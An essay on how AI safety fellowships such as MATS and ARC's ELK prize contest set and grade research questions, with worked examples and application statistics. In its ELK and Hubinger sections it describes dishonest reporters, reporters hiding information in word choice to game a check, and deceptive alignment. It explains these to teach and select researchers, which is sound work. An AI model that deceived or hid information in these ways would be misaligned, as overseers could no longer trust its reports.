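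The applicant could have the computer consider every program that might have produced its observations and discard any that the observations contradict. A program of n bits would get a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that simpler programs count for more. The counting function then has to work on whichever program remains. Suppose the applicant wrote the function for atoms, but the remaining program computes only with fields, from which atoms emerge in some complicated way. The function finds no variable for carbon and returns 0 for every plan.

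If the computer gives a probability of one in a billion to an old theory in which atoms are basic, the expected amount of diamond from a plan is 0.999999999 × 0 + 0.000000001 × d, where d is the amount that the old theory predicts. This expected amount differs between plans only because d does, so the computer acts as if the old theory were true, even though it is almost certain that the theory is false.

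Even with the right laws of physics, the computer must still locate itself in the simulation. A program that computes the whole universe doesn't mark the room where the computer's cameras are, so the computer can't compare the simulation with what its cameras record or work out what its own actions would change. If it could be in any of 2³⁰⁰ places, it needs another 300 bits of information to pick out the right one.

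The computer may also be part of the universe it is simulating. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties facing agents that are part of their environment, which must use models small enough to fit inside the world they describe and must reason about themselves as physical objects. A machine that doesn't know it is a physical object might turn its own circuits into diamond. Arbital's simplified version of the diamond problem avoids much of this by placing the computer outside the physics it acts on and assuming that there are no similar agents around. Hebbar's wording doesn't specify whether the computer is inside the universe. An applicant who asks has noticed that a complete simulation would include the computer running it, which would contain another simulation, and so on.

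A grader shouldn't give applicants more marks just for getting further down this list. Someone who stops at the learned model but proves that no set of correct human records can separate the two functions has done more than someone who mentions weighting programs by length but never writes a counting function. Why an applicant stopped matters more than where. They may have run out of time, wrongly believed that the scheme works, or found an obstacle and worked out which other schemes it defeats. Hebbar's question about how the scheme failed helps a grader tell these cases apart.

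### What is known about the results

Akash Wasil reposted the problems on the day applications were due and urged more people to try them. He was impressed by how well they got people to focus on core problems, come up with their own ideas, and notice and describe what confused them, with a fair amount of structure. The only comment came from a member of Hebbar's team who had helped with the exercises and liked them, but pointed out that most people needed more information before they could choose these over other MATS questions or Richard Ngo's *Alignment research exercises*. Ngo's collection ranges from standard machine learning knowledge to open research questions. It has star ratings for difficulty, but Ngo warned that the ratings might be far off because he hadn't tried to solve every exercise.

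Wasil recommended the problems as practice, which can be worthwhile even if it doesn't rank people well. Someone judging them as a selection test would want to see the answers and know which of their writers later did good research. MIRI doesn't appear to have announced any prizewinners or published any answers, so outsiders can't see what Hebbar and Soares considered excellent.

### ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge

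ARC left a much fuller record of a similar experiment earlier in 2022, a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to report what it knows. The main example in ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* is again a diamond, this time in a vault with cameras and traps that an AI controls. A model predicts what the cameras will show. It may also predict that a thief will take the diamond and put a picture in front of the camera, but people who watch the predicted video will still see a diamond. ARC wanted a way to train a second model, the reporter, to answer truthfully when asked whether the diamond is still there.

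A reporter trained on human answers could become what ARC calls a direct translator, which translates what the predictor knows, or a human simulator, which imitates what a person watching the video would say. These correspond to the two versions of D in the learned-model attempt above, so an applicant who gets that far with Problem 2 has reached ARC's question.

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* turned this into a game. An entrant proposed a training strategy, and ARC tried to describe a possible world in which the strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. To win $5,000, a proposal had to survive every counterexample that ARC had already published. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal that it hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or would take a new idea to break. Entrants could ask basic questions in public. They could also email a rough outline, and if ARC had time,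 it would tell them whether the outline was likely to qualify.

One popular idea, which illustrates how the grading worked, was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. If the thief's picture is perfect, the video is the same whether or not the diamond is there, so a human simulator gives the same answer in both cases while a direct translator gives different ones. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a world consistent with the video, so its answers vary without describing what happened. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals of this kind got only an honourable mention.

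Other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter for answers that helped a second AI. A reporter could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words, and ARC thought this so easy that proposals open to it also got only an honourable mention. Some entrants blocked this, for instance by stripping out variation in wording. ARC could break their proposals only by assuming that a reporter could efficiently hide information in details of the world that people couldn't check. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it gave those entrants full prizes.

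ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. Forecasters had put the chance of an award at 31% (Metaculus, *Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?*, 2022). ALTER's contest, which also had a top prize of $50,000, drew one entry. ARC may have drawn more entries because it supplied worked examples, answered questions and paid for ideas that only had to force a new counterexample, whereas ALTER wanted a new theorem or definition.

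The proposals converged more than ARC expected, mostly on approaches it had already considered. About 90% of them fit into families that ARC described, each with its own counterexamples. This convergence is disappointing for anyone who wants new ideas, but it makes selection easier because a grader can compare many people who faced the same obstacle.

The grading was still uneven, and ARC admits that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, eight of the 25 people who entered by 14 January won a total of $70,000, whereas ARC gave prizes to only 16% of proposals over the whole contest. The early entrants may also have been better, and later ones had to deal with any counterexamples ARC had added in the meantime.

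One entrant complained that ARC had dismissed a proposal with a counterexample that didn't apply to it. After a long exchange, ARC's Paul Christiano realised he had been discussing a different entry by the same person. He then agreed the proposal was more promising than the versions that hidden messages would defeat, and sketched a new counterexample that he had not yet worked out formally. Even a grader with a clear rule and deep knowledge of the problem can misread an answer, and Christiano discovered his mistake only because the entrant could reply.

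### Whether the contest found researchers

Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, wrote that the contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires for ARC". He was on ARC's board, so he was in a position to know, though ARC's own rules put more emphasis on helping people understand its research. ARC had two researchers at the time and wanted one or two more. In *ARC is hiring!*, it welcomed applicants who already had ideas about ELK, "even if they don't work". Applicants still had to complete an interview and a day on site, so a prize could at most help them get noticed.

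ARC hasn't published how many winners it interviewed or hired. One winner, Jacob Hilton, is now an ARC mentor at MATS, but he might have joined ARC without the contest. Other winners were already well known in the field, including Abram Demski, Beth Barnes and Victoria Krakovna. Barnes and Krakovna were both mentors in the MATS cohort for which Hebbar and Soares set their problems. The success of established researchers is mildly reassuring, but it would be more informative to know how many of them entered and won nothing.

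The contest could also reach people with no record in the field. Ben West, a manager who had never done technical safety research, took a week off to try it. He had estimated about a one-in-three chance of making even a little progress. His strategy handled the counterexamples to one family of proposals in ARC's report, though a very similar counterexample broke it. A machine-learning engineer with about seven years' experience thought of two strategies in two hours but was reluctant to submit them for fear of wasting ARC's time. ARC's staff replied that they wanted to see them. Mentors who set open questions will lose some applicants to such doubts, possibly including good ones, because noticing how little one understands is part of the skill they are looking for.

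### Prior reading and agreement with the mentor

An open question may have well-known wrong answers. *Ontology identification* describes specific methods for building a diamond maximiser and the difficulty to expect with each. An applicant who read it the week before could reproduce much of a strong answer to Problem 2, while someone who thought of the same failures unaided might write them up less neatly and get a lower mark.

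ARC's contest gives some idea of how much prior knowledge of alignment helps. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Mark Xu, then one of ARC's two researchers, estimated how long a promising person might take to produce a decent proposal. He allowed about 30 hours for someone with a technical degree who was new to alignment, a third of it for reading the report, and 2 to 8 hours for someone who had already thought a lot about alignment. He expected many working researchers to need less than one hour. Giving everyone eight hours would therefore mostly test whether they already had the background. Xu added that failing to produce a proposal in the time doesn't show that someone would be a bad researcher, even though succeeding is evidence that they would be a good one.

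David Dalrymple, one of the prizewinners, estimated in the comments on *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that he would have been half as likely to have his idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He divided the credit using the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri adds nothing if he comes first and half the value if he comes second, so his share is a quarter. Dalrymple therefore suggested that ARC give Viteri 25% of his prize, and believed that it had done so.

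Mentors can reduce the advantage of prior reading, though they can't remove it. ARC gave all entrants the same long report and a list of known counterexamples, so repeating a familiar objection earned nothing. A mentor who sets the diamond problem could likewise hand out the three failed attempts above and ask for a new one. Mentors could also let applicants assume that the AI knows the true laws of physics and its own location. Most of the published difficulties with the simulation then disappear, and applicants have to think about what remains. It also helps to ask applicants what they had already read, though not everyone will answer honestly.

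The risk that applicants are marked on whether they agree with the mentor is harder to deal with. Problem 1 is about whether arguments for catastrophe are valid, and Soares, who ran the stream with Hebbar, led the institute that the arguments' author co-founded. Hebbar invited applicants to look for flaws, but a grader who has found an argument convincing for years will tend to read a supposed flaw as a misunderstanding. Quintin Pope, another mentor in the same cohort, later published *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, and he and Soares might well have given the same answer to Problem 1 different marks. This is a reason to worry about the question, but it isn't evidence of bias, because nobody outside knows how Hebbar and Soares graded.

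Some agreement may be desirable, since a fellow who thinks the mentor's whole agenda rests on a mistake will probably be unhappy during the three months. But a mentor can ask about this directly and keep the answer separate from the score for reasoning.

Problem 2 and the ELK contest depend less on agreement because they state their assumptions. An applicant can design a scheme for an unlimited computer without believing that one exists. ARC judged proposals by the worst case it could describe, and a reader objected that this ruled out the most promising directions. That reader could still have entered and won under ARC's rules. ARC's outlook still affected the prizes, because ARC suspected that better training data alone couldn't solve ELK and said it would hold such proposals to a higher bar. An entrant who correctly believed that better data was enough would have been at a disadvantage,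 but would have known about it beforehand.

For a question like Problem 1, the mentor could also assign the conclusions. Applicants would spend half the task making the best case that a given argument defeats the proposal, and the other half making the best case that it doesn't. The grader could then mark both cases without having to decide which conclusion is right. This would reveal less about the applicant's own judgment, but a short interview could cover that.

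### Whether applicants are doing unpaid research

If good answers are valuable as research, as Hebbar expected, then applicants who win neither a prize nor a place have done some unpaid research. ARC's contest was fairly generous by this standard, paying an average of about $1,390 per proposal. Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the ELK report, guessed that she would need about 20 hours to read the report and write a proposal, which would make the average about $70 an hour. But around 140 of the 197 proposals earned nothing, and the average leaves out everyone who gave up before submitting.

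Some people didn't mind the time they spent. Karnofsky spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have won $15,000 if he had been eligible, and a good part of it felt like leisure. One entrant who had spent a lot of time on what seemed to be blind alleys commented on *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that he had at least learned some basics of modern machine learning. People with less free time may mind more, and they are less likely to leave comments.

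Mentors should also settle who may use applicants' ideas. Entrants to ARC's contest allowed ARC to publish their proposals under the entrants' names, and could publish the proposals themselves once the contest had ended or ARC had posted a counterexample. A fellowship mentor who reads dozens of answers to an open research question will probably find something useful, perhaps from an applicant they reject. Promising to credit such ideas takes almost no effort, and applicants who trust the promise have less reason to withhold their best idea.

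## Setting questions on reading, argument and research ideas

Mentors can also ask applicants to write about other people's research. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, set questions on a paper he had co-written about how training might produce an AI system with a goal of its own. As of May 2024, MATS's page for his stream, *Deceptive Alignment*, listed two compulsory questions, each to be answered in 250 to 1,000 words, and an optional one.

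For the first, applicants briefly summarise the arguments in the paper that they consider most important, without using any terminology specific to it. For the second, they write one of three essays:

- which argument in the paper is most likely to be wrong, and why
- whether most of the existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe) comes from inner alignment, outer alignment or neither
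- one way to structure training so as to reduce inner alignment problems

Outer alignment means making the training score reward what the developers want. Inner alignment means making the trained system pursue what the score rewards. The optional question was about deceptive alignment, in which a system does what training rewards only as a means to some other goal. MATS called it difficult and told applicants to try it only if they enjoyed the challenge. Hubinger could learn a lot from a good answer but little from a blank one.

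### What banning the paper's terms tests

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced many terms, explained them in a glossary, and included a one-sentence summary under most headings in its table of contents. An applicant could write a respectable summary from the first two pages, with every term in the right place, without knowing what any of them meant.

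The central term is "mesa-optimizer". Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score highly by a standard represented inside the system. The usual training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for network parameters that score well. If the network it finds is itself an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer.

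The terms can hide a mistake, as they may have for Kay, an applicant whose answers for another MATS mentor are public as *SERI MATS - Interdisciplinary AI Safety*. Kay was free to use them, and described a mesa-optimizer as what results when the learned algorithm "produces an optimizer itself". In Hubinger and colleagues' paper, the learned algorithm is itself the optimizer, and a note warns readers not to imagine a separate agent inside the network. Kay may just have worded the sentence loosely, since a later maze example gets the main idea right, but a grader who saw only that sentence couldn't tell whether Kay had misunderstood.

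Banning the paper's new terms is reasonable, because Hubinger himself has summarized the paper without them. When the host of AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, asked him for a summary, he said the paper was about what happens when you train a model and "that model is itself doing optimization", searching for ways to accomplish some objective.

A mentor who copies the question should list the words applicants can't use. "Optimizer" is a common machine learning term that the paper uses more narrowly, and "inner alignment" comes from the paper but appears in Hubinger's own second question. The paper's glossary would work as the list.

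### A worked example

The two restatements of "mesa-optimizer" below are illustrations, not answers from real applicants. The first swaps in synonyms:

> A sub-optimiser is a goal-directed process that arises within a larger one. Its goals may differ from those of the larger process, which is dangerous if the sub-optimiser becomes powerful.

The second keeps the mechanism:

> Training adjusts a network's numbers until the network scores well. A network can score well by considering several plans each time it runs, predicting where each would lead and picking the best by an internal measure that nobody wrote. Training kept that measure because the plans it ranked highest scored well in the training cases, but in new cases the plans it ranks highest may score badly.

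A grader can start by putting the paper's terms back into each restatement. In the first, "mesa-optimizer" can replace "sub-optimiser", and "base optimizer", the paper's name for the training algorithm, can replace "larger goal-directed process". The result reads like a sentence from the paper, so the applicant has replaced the terms with synonyms without explaining them. The second restatement has no phrase that one of the terms could replace.

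The next check is to try both restatements on particular systems, such as the paper's own example of a bottle cap. A cap keeps water in the bottle, but only because a person searched for a shape that would.

| System | Is it a mesa-optimizer? | By the first restatement | By the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No, it doesn't search | Unclear | No |
| Chess program with a search that people wrote by hand | No, training didn't produce the search | Unclear | No |
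| Trained network that compares plans and picks one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained network that moves towards anything red by reflex | No, it compares nothing | Probably yes | No |

The last row is the hardest, and adapts another of the paper's examples. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head for a red object. An applicant working from the first restatement would probably call any agent that does this a mesa-optimizer, because it seems to have a goal that differs from the one in training. But the agent might be following a reflex. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, so nobody can tell from the agent's behavior alone whether it is one.

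A writer who restates a paper in synonyms may still understand some of it. *my naive take on risks from learned optimization*, a public summary that doesn't appear to be an application answer, calls the paper's two optimizers a "parent" and a "child". These words are misleading because a child is a separate being. The summary also uses a teacher and a student as an example, although a teacher doesn't create the student. But the writer also asks what experiment could test the claim that training favours simpler algorithms, which is a better question than many fluent summaries would lead to. A grader should therefore mark down the restatement but read the rest of the answer.

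Other theory mentors could use the same kind of question. MATS says Richard Ngo's stream, for example, mainly suits people with strong mathematical backgrounds who have read some of his work on coalitions of agents. Asking applicants to summarize that work without his terminology would show whether they had read it. It would also show how clearly they reason, which is his main criterion.

### Asking which argument is wrong

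Hubinger's first essay prompt is narrower than it looks, because an answer has to identify an argument that is wrong. Dan Hendrycks, the mentor Kay applied to, asked more broadly for a critique of 250 to 500 words of any prominent work or agenda in alignment theory. Kay chose *Risks from Learned Optimization* and objected that it had little experimental evidence, ignored large language models and offered few solutions. All three complaints could be fair even if every argument in the paper were sound, so Kay's critique would not have answered Hubinger's prompt.

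The complaint about language models comes closest. Kay could have claimed that learning to predict text doesn't favour networks that search, and that the paper's argument therefore fails for the systems that matter most. That claim may be false, but a grader could examine it.

Kay did better with Hendrycks's other question, which asked for a summary of two posts and gave bonus points for disagreement. One post argued that safety culture is the most important indirect influence on AI safety. Kay replied that this claim rested on one expert's authority, and that safety budgets and team sizes, which the post listed as separate influences, might be part of safety culture. This criticism is useful because it picks out a claim and explains what its support lacks.

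Some objections to Hubinger's paper are too easy because Hubinger and colleagues already concede them. They compare training to evolution, which produced human brains that pursue goals other than spreading genes, but admit that the comparison won't survive close scrutiny. They also admit that they don't know whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent goals. Applicants add nothing by repeating these concessions, but they do add something if they work out what follows from one. For instance, if a system can have coherent goals without searching, then developers who inspect networks for search will miss some dangerous systems.

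In the second essay, about where most of the risk comes from, the answer can depend on how applicants count catastrophes that need more than one kind of failure. Suppose 30% of possible catastrophes need only a failure of outer alignment, 30% need only a failure of inner alignment and 40% need both. Each kind of failure then plays a part in 70% of catastrophes, so an applicant could truthfully call either one the source of the majority. Careful applicants will say how they are counting before they argue, while others may write a confident essay without noticing that its conclusion depends on that choice.

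The third essay is a small research proposal. A grader can test it the way ARC tested entries to its contest, by looking for a case where the proposed training goes wrong.

### Summarising an idea and joining a dispute

Vivek Hebbar and Nate Soares also included two optional questions on reading in their 2022 problems. For Problem 3, applicants chose a long piece of alignment research, such as ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge or John Wentworth's agenda. They wrote up to 100 words each on its main idea and on "what properties of reality are required for that idea to work", then summarised the key points. Hebbar warned that the reading could be 10 to 100 pages long.

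The second hundred words are harder to take from the source, because researchers don't always state their assumptions. Suppose an applicant picks ARC's report and gives the main idea as training a truthful reporter. A weak answer might be that AI must keep improving and companies must adopt the method, since almost any alignment proposal needs that. A better answer is that the predictor's internal state must contain the fact that the diamond has gone, and that training must favour a direct translator over a human simulator. To tell the answers apart, a grader can imagine that each condition is false and ask whether this idea in particular would fail.

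Hebbar meant Problem 3 largely to find good technical distillers, people who explain others' technical work clearly, though he thought it also gave some information about researchers. Someone can have one ability without the other. One participant in MATS's summer 2022 program summarized a method of Hubinger's for judging proposals, and warned readers that the summary rested on a relatively shallow understanding. Such a summary can still save readers time. A mentor choosing researchers should probably give more weight to the second hundred words than to the first, since the second hundred require some analysis.

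For Problem 4, applicants read Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe, or a reply to it by Paul Christiano or DeepMind's alignment team, then analysed a specific point of their choice. The main danger is that applicants will repeat the arguments of whichever side they find more convincing. In a good answer, the applicant identifies the exact claim on which the two sides disagree.

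In the dispute about the first critical try, for example, both sides can accept that developers learn from failed tests in fake environments. They disagree about whether a system that behaves well in those environments will also behave well when the stakes are real. An applicant who identifies this disagreement can then ask what would make the system behave differently, which goes beyond both texts.

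### Asking for a research proposal

MATS applicants often have to propose their own research ideas. One applicant for summer 2024 was given four kinds of questions: past experience, follow-up research to a paper or topic, concepts in alignment, and a programming experiment to carry out in a notebook. Some mentors wanted a few sentences and others wanted several hundred words. Research ideas were also the most common topic in the applicant's interviews, and interviewers often asked for more concrete versions.

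By autumn 2026, the applicant who won a place in an OpenAI stream had found that the most common question was about a research direction of interest. This was based on 14 questions from nine streams. The applicant chose those streams after ticking both the empirical and the theory track, so the finding may not hold for theory streams alone.

Proposals can also form a separate work test. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) reports that a MATS mentor requested one from an applicant who hadn't applied to work with that mentor. Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute set the same applicant essays for Astra, another fellowship. According to the applicant, such essay prompts may call for thoughts on an agenda or a phenomenon, or for new research questions.

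Current theory streams mostly settle projects after admission. According to MATS, Abram Demski discusses topics with his fellows and aims to choose one by the second week, and Ngo and Patrick Butlin also talk through ideas with theirs. One stream on improving how people reason and make decisions together, listed on the theory page in May 2026, asked for interests and "a proposal or two right away", but seemingly from people it had already accepted. For these mentors, a proposal in an application would be more a sample of thinking than a plan of work. It would show whether the applicant can turn a vague interest into a definite question, which matters more than whether the project would fit into the length of the fellowship.

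MATS's *strategy and forecasting* describes a suitable prompt from a stream in a neighbouring track. Applicants either sharpen one of three project ideas into a more specific question that reflects their own interests or propose something else. Sharpening a given idea is easier to grade because several applicants start from the same place, and it gives less of an advantage to people who already know the literature.

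Applicants could sharpen a question from Demski's stream page: when should one learning process with limited computing power come to trust another? One applicant might ask for "a mathematical theory of trust", which is vaguer than the original. Another might imagine a forecaster watching a rival make predictions, and ask how many successes in a row would justify copying the rival if the rival chooses which questions to answer. The second applicant has noticed that a forecaster can build a perfect record by answering only easy questions.

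### What makes a proposal original

The applicant who joined the OpenAI stream advised others not to propose a follow-up that the paper itself suggests, because it shows no original thought. For example, *Risks from Learned Optimization* says in a footnote that someone will probably need to examine its assumption about search and coherent goals. An applicant who proposes to "investigate whether search leads to coherent goals" is only repeating that footnote.

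A more original proposal might start by asking how to test whether training favours simpler algorithms, a question that *my naive take on risks from learned optimization* leaves unanswered. Suppose a network must learn routes through mazes, and each route has 50 moves with four possible directions per move, so storing it takes 100 bits. If a program that finds routes by searching takes 5,000 bits, a stored list is shorter only if there are fewer than 50 mazes. The applicant predicts that networks trained on a few mazes will memorise and that those trained on many will search, and proposes to prove a version of this for a simple class of programs.

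A good applicant would find a flaw in the prediction. In a maze without loops, anyone who keeps one hand on the wall will eventually reach the exit. This rule is far shorter than either program and involves no search. The applicant could repair the proposal by rewarding only the shortest route, because following the wall leads into dead ends. The question would then be whether some other short rule finds shortest routes without comparing alternatives.

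Neither the footnote nor the public summary contains the wall-following case or the repair, so the applicant must have added something. The idea may still not be new to the field, and a mentor who doesn't know the literature on mazes or program length may overrate it. Mentors can ask applicants to name the closest earlier work and explain how their own idea differs from it.

The same applicant advised choosing a topic that few others will write about. This may help someone stand out, but a mentor shouldn't reward it, since a topic may be unpopular for good reason.

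### Prompts that fluent writing alone can't answer

The main weakness of all these questions is that graders can mistake fluent prose for understanding. A good writer can summarise an argument smoothly without being able to use it, and applicants can now get fluent prose from a language model. Wentworth worried about the opposite problem, that aspiring theorists explain good ideas badly. The remedy for both problems is to ask for something checkable besides prose.

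One way is to add a case that the reading doesn't discuss. The Association of American Medical Colleges does this in its entrance exam for American medical schools, where one type of reading question takes the passage as given and asks how its ideas apply to a new situation (*Applying or Extrapolating Ideas from the Passage to New Contexts*). After the summary, Hubinger could describe the chess program and the red-seeking network from the table above and ask which is the kind of system the paper is about. A sentence of explanation for each would be enough, and applicants who explain things badly could still get the cases right.

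For an essay that defends an opinion, the mentor can ask for a crux, a claim that would change the applicant's conclusion if it were false. Someone who argues that most risk comes from inner alignment might name the claim that training often produces networks that search. The grader can then check whether the essay depends on that claim. Applicants may play safe by naming something nearly certain, such as that AI will keep improving, so the mentor can ask for the crux they are least sure of.

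Applicants can describe a result that would show their proposed idea to be wrong. In empirical work, this is usually the outcome of an experiment. A theorist can describe a counterexample, such as the wall-following rule for the maze proposal, or a special case where the conjecture might fail but would have to hold if it were true. "The theory might turn out not to be useful" doesn't count, because nobody could tell when that had happened.

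These additions take up space, so a mentor who wants all three in one answer should allow more than Hubinger's minimum of 250 words or ask for a shorter essay. Nobody appears to have tested whether the additions help mentors pick better researchers.

Interviewers can also ask about a proposal, but should let applicants reread it first. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* reports that its writer had half forgotten a proposal when a Google DeepMind interviewer brought it up, and that the applicant who joined the OpenAI stream was similarly unprepared. Both still won fellowships, the first with a different mentor. An interviewer could send applicants their proposal the day before and then change one of its assumptions during the interview, for example by adding loops to the maze.

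## Choosing the length and order of tasks

A mentor may give the same task to a hundred people or more, so making it an hour longer can add at least a hundred hours to their combined work. Three MATS applicants have published estimates of the hours they spent. The figures for winter 2026 come from *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*.

| Hours spent on | Summer 2024 | Winter 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
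|---|---|---|---|
| General application | not given | 4 | 2 |
| Mentors' or streams' questions | 6–7 | 13 | 20–25 |
| Tests | reused an old score | 5 | 4 |
| Follow-up questions and interviews | about 24 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 31 | 22 | 35–40 |
| Mentors or streams that accepted them | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The autumn applicant, who won the place in an OpenAI stream, wrote 14 answers for nine streams, about 4,500 words in total, at roughly an hour and a half per answer. MATS had suggested 45 to 90 minutes for a strong response, but the applicant thought it took closer to two hours, mainly because working out research proposals took longer than writing them up. The applicant had about a week to complete the answers and two tests, and later thought 24 hours in total would have been enough.

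A suggested time is a poor guide to how long people will spend on a task, and a word limit helps little when most of the time goes into thinking. Mentors can get a better estimate by asking a current fellow to do the task and record the hours.

Most applicants also apply elsewhere. The winter applicant spent about 52 hours on six programs that season. One of them, ERA, made an offer after three and a half hours of work. Its process was a form, a recorded interview with 30 seconds to think about each prompt, and an hour with an interviewer. This saves applicants time, but 30 seconds of thought per prompt is very little to judge a theorist on.

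### Nanda's twelve-hour test

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally), sets a much longer work test, which MATS describes as about 12 hours of research. In his 2025 round, applicants chose a problem in the field, worked on it for about 12 hours and at most 20, and sent him a write-up. They could spend up to two more hours on a summary, and general study beforehand didn't count toward the time limit. Nanda also accepted existing work but held it to a higher standard.

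His main reason is that he wants the best people, not just those with the best credentials. A sample of research lets him judge potential, though he admits the result is "still super noisy". Five of his eight fellows in an earlier cohort had little experience of the field. He also thinks the task is fairly realistic, and he tries to make it worth doing whatever the outcome. Some rejected applicants have told him they enjoyed it enough to pursue a research career, though applicants who resented spending 12 hours on it were probably less likely to write to him.

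Nanda doesn't admit people based on the 12-hour research test alone. He then pays about 32 people to spend five weeks online, ending with a two-week research sprint in pairs, and admits about eight of them, largely based on the sprint. A single written task is unlikely to be decisive for a theory mentor either.

MATS has some data on whether Nanda finds people whom a central screen would miss. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 23 of his trainees also went through the central process in summer 2026. Of these, 14 were rejected on their central score, but streams ranked eight of those 14. This would be stronger evidence that he finds such people if other mentors had ranked them, but MATS warns that Nanda may have ranked them himself through his separate process.

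Nanda's hope that even rejected applicants will benefit may be harder to fulfil with theoretical tasks. There are few quick checks on theoretical work, so applicants could spend all 12 hours on a useless definition without noticing. A mentor who sets a long theoretical task should therefore plan to send some feedback.

### Two accounts of what won a place

The summer 2024 applicant thought afterwards that written answers had mattered less than expected. The applicant answered questions from 13 mentors, three of whom offered interviews. Nine other mentors also offered interviews. One mentor made an offer even though the applicant had answered none of their questions. Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes and relied largely on live brainstorming. The applicant wished they had practised brainstorming instead of reading mentors' papers so carefully.

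In autumn 2026, the applicant who joined the OpenAI stream had the opposite impression. During the only interview, one essay seemed to have been the main reason for the invitation. That essay detailed which models to use and how intermediate results would change the plan. The interview lasted 25 minutes and opened with a presentation on a paper the applicant had received the day before.

Both impressions could be right. The 2024 applicant had worked on a published AI safety benchmark and on evaluations at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and mentors asked about both. The 2026 applicant had papers in mathematics and automated planning but nothing in AI safety, so the essay may have been the best evidence the streams had. The applicants also spent different amounts of time on their answers, about 35 minutes per mentor in 2024 and about two and a half hours per stream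 in 2026.

One applicant's account can show that something is possible, such as getting an offer without answering a mentor's questions, and it is good evidence of how long the tasks took. It is much weaker evidence of why a mentor chose someone, because applicants see the invitation but not the discussion behind it. The same 2026 applicant wrote essays for eight other streams and was rejected by all of them. Both accounts also come from successful applicants, and someone else may have written an equally good essay that year and heard nothing.

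### Putting the short task first

Suppose 200 people apply for one place and each does a two-hour task, for a total of 400 hours. If they each do a half-hour task instead, and the best 20 then do a six-hour one, the total is 100 + 120 = 220 hours. The 180 people rejected at the first stage spend half an hour each instead of two hours, and the mentor gets three times as much work from each of the remaining 20.

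Using two stages may also save the mentor time. Reading 200 answers to a two-hour task, at ten minutes each, would take about 33 hours. Reading 200 short answers at three minutes each, then 20 long ones at 30 minutes each, would take 20 hours.

The short task can eliminate the best person. If ability and scores both follow a bell curve and the half-hour score has a correlation of 0.5 with ability, the best of the 200 will reach the final 20 only slightly more than half the time. With a correlation of 0.7, it happens about four times in five. To reduce this risk, a mentor could send 40 people through to a three-hour task. The total is still 220 hours, but at a correlation of 0.5 the best person's chance of getting through rises to about 72%. A single two-hour task can also miss that person, since the mentor has to pick one winner out of 200 from its scores.

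Short tasks are particularly risky for theoretical work because they favour people who think quickly. Someone who needs an evening to find the right definition may have nothing to show after half an hour. An easy screening problem, such as part one of the trap problem above, is a safer first stage. An open question like the diamond problem belongs in the second stage, where the mentor has time to read the answers properly.

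A little evidence from MATS suggests that an early screen can reject applicants whom mentors want. In summer 2026, MATS sent 14 applicants to the streams even though its central process had rejected them, because they had scored in the top tenth on the CodeSignal coding test. Streams ranked five of these applicants, but none of the 14 lowest scorers among those who had passed normally, so MATS concludes that the exception "added clear value".

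That comparison is too generous. The 14 exceptions had an average central score of 2.55, compared with 0.06 for the lowest scorers and 2.46 for all empirical applicants at that stage, so it is unclear why the process had rejected them. Streams ranked 36% of the exceptions and 19% of all those empirical applicants, but with only 14 exceptions, the 95% confidence interval for the 36% runs from 16% to 61%.

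The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London organisation that studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, puts its tasks in roughly the order suggested here. Its fellowship includes some conceptual work, for instance on how AI systems could bargain without making conflict worse. Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Summer Research Fellowship 2026* sets out four stages:

1. a form that takes as little as five minutes
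2. long-form questions that take one to three hours
3. a research test of about eight hours, for which applicants receive £350
4. an interview by video call

Applicants had 11 days for the questions and 16 for the test. This is easier than the single week at MATS, particularly for people with jobs, but the whole process ran from a March deadline to decisions in late May. In the empirical part of the fellowship, candidates present their test results at the interview, so the interviewer can also ask about the eight hours of work.

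A stream that Anthropic and OpenAI ran together at MATS also saved its long task for late in the process. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that the stream reviewed about 600 empirical applicants and sent a five-hour engineering test to between 80 and 112 of them. Of these, 87 finished it and six received offers. The test took the finishers about 435 hours in total, and would have taken 3,000 if all 600 applicants had completed it.

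Among the finishers, MATS's score from the application materials correlated at only 0.046 with the test score. A mentor who used such a score to decide who takes a long test might pass over many people who would do well on it. But the finishers had all passed several earlier stages of selection, which tends to hide a correlation, and with so few finishers the true figure could be anywhere from -0.17 to 0.26.

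Interviews usually come last. MATS says that most of its streams hold them at the final stage, which makes sense because they take up the mentor's time. The 2024 applicant mentions invitations where something like nine of 200 candidates were interviewed for one place. At half an hour each, nine interviews would take the mentor four and a half hours, while interviewing all 200 candidates would take 100. In 2022, MATS made a research sprint the final stage, but few mentors can watch people work for two weeks before deciding.

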